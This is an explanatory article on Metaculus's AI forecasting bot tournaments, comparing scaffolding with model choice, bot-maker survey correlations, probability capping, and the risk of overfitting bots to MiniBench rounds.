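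Two questions from the round were about where the Community Prediction on another Metaculus question would stand in a week or two. One of them involved a question on whether the clothing company Inditex would remain among the EU's ten most valuable companies. Bots had to say whether the crowd's forecast would stay above 40%, and it did. The custom bot found a ranking that put Inditex tenth, 5–6% ahead of the next company, and answered 58%. The ordinary Metac Bot answered 20%.

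The same reliance on sources hurt the custom bot on a question about American tax credits. It found several legal analyses saying that a new law already required manufacturers to use domestic materials, and answered 74% on the assumption that Metaculus forecasters would notice and raise their estimates. They didn't, and the Metac Bot's 15% was much closer. The question depended on how fast forecasters would react to the news, so the legal research was mostly irrelevant.

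### Where things stood when MiniBench began

In the quarterly tournament of April to June 2025, a Metac Bot running OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96. It scored 5,131 points against 5,899 for the winner, Panshul42, and Metaculus could not rule out that the difference was due to luck.

The Metac Bot is simple. It runs one news search through AskNews, and its prompt has instructions for the model to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. On yes-or-no questions, the bot submits the median of its five forecasts. If one run misreads something and the five answers are 30%, 35%, 35%, 40% and 85%, the bot still submits 35%.

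Panshul42's bot did much more research. It wrote two reports on each question, one on how often similar things had happened and one on the details of the case. At first it got these from ready-made research services. Later it searched Google in six or seven steps, so that each search could guide the next, and downloaded the web pages themselves. For the forecast it also used five runs, but split them among three models: two of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, two of o4-mini and one of o3. Panshul42 spent between 41 and 80 hours on the bot, mostly reading its output and fixing what looked wrong, and won $7,550.

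The extra work produced a lead of at most 15%, and Metaculus concluded that the model mattered more than the scaffolding. But the simple Metac Bot did so well partly because many of its competitors used weaker models. Few makers asked for o3, which was expensive, when Metaculus offered to pay for models.

TomL2bot gives a fairer idea of what scaffolding could do at the time, because it used only one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Metaculus ran a plain bot on the same one. TomL2bot came 8th, averaging 9.5 points a question, and the plain bot came 18th, averaging 4.6. The margins of error on these averages overlap, and Metaculus found few other bots that beat their plain equivalents. TomL2bot's maker had written the original Metac Bot prompts while working at Metaculus, but his own bot was still fairly simple. He worked mainly on the final prompt, combined several forecasts and stopped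 the bot from giving extreme probabilities. He also had it look up forecasts on similar Metaculus questions, which didn't help.

### Scaffolding starts to pay

In the seasonal tournament of autumn 2025, the best standard Metac Bot came 14th of 134. A modified version that searched more thoroughly, following up on what it found, came 10th. Metaculus reports that the top five custom bots beat plain bots running the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 points per question.

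Of the 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey, 34 used a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* says that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone has such a model.

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the models, which improve by roughly 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the range of 5 to 11 points equals six months to a year of progress. Even that range is probably too high, because the top five bots were chosen for their scores, and some of them will have been lucky.

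In spring 2026 the best Metac Bot came 18th of 173, and for the first time none reached the top ten. Relative to the size of the field, 18th was about the same as the earlier 14th of 134, since both are about a tenth of the way down. The Metac Bots' relative standing fell mainly between the spring and autumn of 2025.

The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, resembles a larger version of Panshul42's bot. According to its maker's description in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, it runs several research services at once and has a model read screenshots of the web pages that will decide the answer. It then combines several forecasts and checks them against the platform's rules. Seven of the top ten makers were hobbyists.

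Some makers do well repeatedly. Of the seven outside bots that Metaculus picked for its ten-bot team in spring 2025, three (pgodzinai, manticAI and CumulativeBot) finished in the top ten again a year later, while Panshul42 did not. Chance alone would put fewer than one of the seven there on average.

### Which model to use

The Metac Bots are the best way to compare models because they all use the same prompt. In the spring 2026 season, the bot using GPT-5.1 came first, averaging 11.3 points against the other Metac Bots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed with 8.9, GPT-5.2 with 8.6 and o3 with 8.5. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. But o3, which had clearly won a year earlier, was still close behind much newer models.

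Of the four leading bots, all but o3 used models set to high reasoning effort, which seems to help. Metaculus tested eight models at both a standard and a higher setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. If the tests were independent, this would happen by chance only once in 256 tries, but they weren't fully independent because they used the same questions. The difference was large for GPT-5.1, which scored 11.3 points at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one. In the spring of 2025, however, o3 had done slightly worse on its high setting.

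Outside competitors had moved to newer models. Of the ten best-placed makers who answered the spring survey, nine used GPT-5.4 for at least part of the final forecast. Using GPT-5.4 was also the feature most closely linked to a bot's score, with a correlation of 0.42 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Using Claude Opus models was not linked to score, and one maker blamed a poor season on switching to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through, saying it was overconfident.

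By late November 2026, Anthropic's models held the top three places on Metaculus's model leaderboard: Claude Opus 5 with 15.9, Claude Fable 5 with 15.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 13.7. Many models followed within about a point of each other, from Gemini 3.7 Flash with 11.8 to GPT-5 with 11.0, and o3 was still among them with 11.3. These scores can't be compared with those from mid-2026, because GPT-5.1 has since dropped from about 16 to 11.5, which is too large a fall for an unchanged model. The gaps between models on the same day are more meaningful. The newest models may be missing, since Metaculus lists a model only once it has enough forecasts to compare.

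Paying for one of the top three models was worthwhile for a bot maker in November, but the choice among the next dozen made little difference. The makers who concluded in spring that Opus was no help would have needed to reconsider by autumn.

### What the surveys can and can't settle

After both the autumn and spring seasons, Metaculus asked bot makers how they had built their bots and compared the answers with the bots' scores in the seasonal tournament. Some practices that looked good in autumn made no visible difference in spring.

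| Practice | Correlation with score, autumn 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capping probabilities | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Using more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Calculating how often similar events happen | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
| Spending more hours on the bot | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The autumn figures come from 39 makers, 29 of whom had won prizes, and the spring figures from about 41. Chance can change the results a lot in groups this small. Metaculus also tested 33 features in spring, so one or two should look significant even if none of them mattered. Four did, but none remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests.

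Prize winners in autumn used 1.75 research sources on average, and the others used 1.00. Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that a practice like this works, because people who pay for a second source probably also spend more time and money on everything else. Winners also made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others.

Combining several forecasts has the longest record. In spring 2025, prize winners who did this scored about 1,800 points more than those who didn't, after Metaculus adjusted for missed questions, although only 19 makers answered that survey. In autumn, 86% of prize winners did it, and several makers said that cutting the number of runs to save money had backfired. In spring 2026, the correlation between combining forecasts and performance was slightly negative, at −0.19. This is weak evidence against the practice, because if nearly everyone combines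 forecasts, one or two good bots among the few that don't can make the correlation negative.

Metaculus published the autumn results on 1 May 2026, after the last spring questions had closed, so makers had little chance to act on them.

### Whether to cap

Capping means setting a limit, such as 5% and 95%, that the bot's forecasts cannot go beyond. Suppose every other bot gives an event 80%. A bot's score then looks like this:

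| Forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | +21 | −300 |
| 95% | +17 | −139 |

Capping a 99% forecast at 95% lowers a bot's score by 4 points when the bot is right and raises it by 161 when it is wrong. The cap raises the bot's average score if events it calls 99% certain fail to happen more than about once in 40 times. If those events happen 99% of the time, the bot loses about 2.5 points a question by capping. If they happen only 95% of the time, it gains about 4.

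A good bot can recover from one confident mistake well within a season, although Metaculus argues that such a mistake can wipe out a season's gains. GreeneiBot2 averaged 19 points a question in spring, so it would make up for a loss of 300 points in about 16 questions. That is a small part of a season but more than a quarter of a MiniBench round.

The evidence that capping helps in practice is weak. In autumn, seven of the top 15 prize winners (47%) capped their forecasts, compared with four makers (29%) in the lower half. The spring survey found no evidence that capping helped. The samples were small, so both results are consistent with a modest benefit. One maker who let the bot go as far as 0.1% and 99.9% in spring thought this had made little difference, but hadn't checked.

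The evidence is better against the opposite practice, extremizing, which pushes forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. Makers who extremized in spring tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.30), and several stopped doing it. This correlation also wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, but it is what one would expect if many bots are already too confident.

One or two rounds of MiniBench are too few for a maker to tell whether a cap on extreme forecasts helps. If a bot makes ten near-certain forecasts in a round and 5% of them are wrong on average, it will have no misses in about six rounds out of ten. After such a round, the maker would conclude that the cap was lowering the bot's score for no benefit. Counting the misses over several rounds, or over a whole season, is safer.

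### What makers got out of MiniBench

Some makers used the rounds to find bugs, as Metaculus recommends. In Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, a maker on their third round advises newcomers to first get the bot to answer every question, then read each forecast and fix whatever could cause a disaster. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in spring 2026, lost 80 points on one question because of a unit error and about 150 by missing ten questions.

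A trial round might have helped the maker who came 20th in autumn with a simple bot and about 63rd in spring with a much more complicated one. The new version combined forecasts differently, extremized them and blended in the Community Prediction. It also gave no forecast when it hadn't found enough research, which the maker thinks led to missed questions. Any MiniBench round would have revealed the missed questions, but finding out which of the other changes hurt the bot's performance would have taken much longer because the maker had made them all together.

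MiniBench's other attraction is that nobody knows the answers yet. One team found that its bot looked far better on old questions than on live ones because its searches turned up the outcomes. The team now recommends testing on future events, or on short questions that a maker generates and resolves automatically. MiniBench regularly provides such questions. Ten of the 58 makers who answered the spring survey had entered only MiniBench.

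Only 54% of participants in the autumn survey had found MiniBench valuable, but none of the 37 makers whose advice Metaculus published in spring called the rounds misleading. The closest to a complaint came from a maker who found the results "quite variable" and hard to extract by hand, and who urged others to build tools for reviewing them. Another maker had the bot track its own scores as questions resolved, and called this their most useful development tool.

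### Getting too good at MiniBench

A maker who keeps adjusting a bot to do well in MiniBench may end up with one that is good only at MiniBench. Some of what a bot learns from data-series questions is useful elsewhere. The spring 2026 season included a question about the average American petrol price in April, and a bot that has learned to fetch the latest figure and allow for normal swings will do well on that. The same habit doesn't help with another question from that season, which asked whether the US government would be treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 1 May.

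Questions about the Community Prediction are riskier to learn from. A bot scored better on the tax credit question if it assumed that the crowd would not react. A maker who responded by telling the bot to distrust legal analysis would probably make it worse at questions about the law.

Metaculus saw something similar with a different target. It used software to improve a prompt for GPT-4.1 by bringing its forecasts closer to the Community Prediction. The new prompt beat the old one on that measure but did worse on about 350 live questions in the autumn 2025 season, averaging 2.8 points against the old prompt's 4.7. The gap is small enough to be luck, but the improvement on the test clearly did not carry over to the live questions.

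Makers can limit the damage by using separate routines for different types of question. One maker in the spring survey recommended "very different processes depending on the question type". A maker could then tune the routine for prices and statistics on MiniBench, and leave the one for politics and court cases unchanged until there are seasonal results to judge it by.
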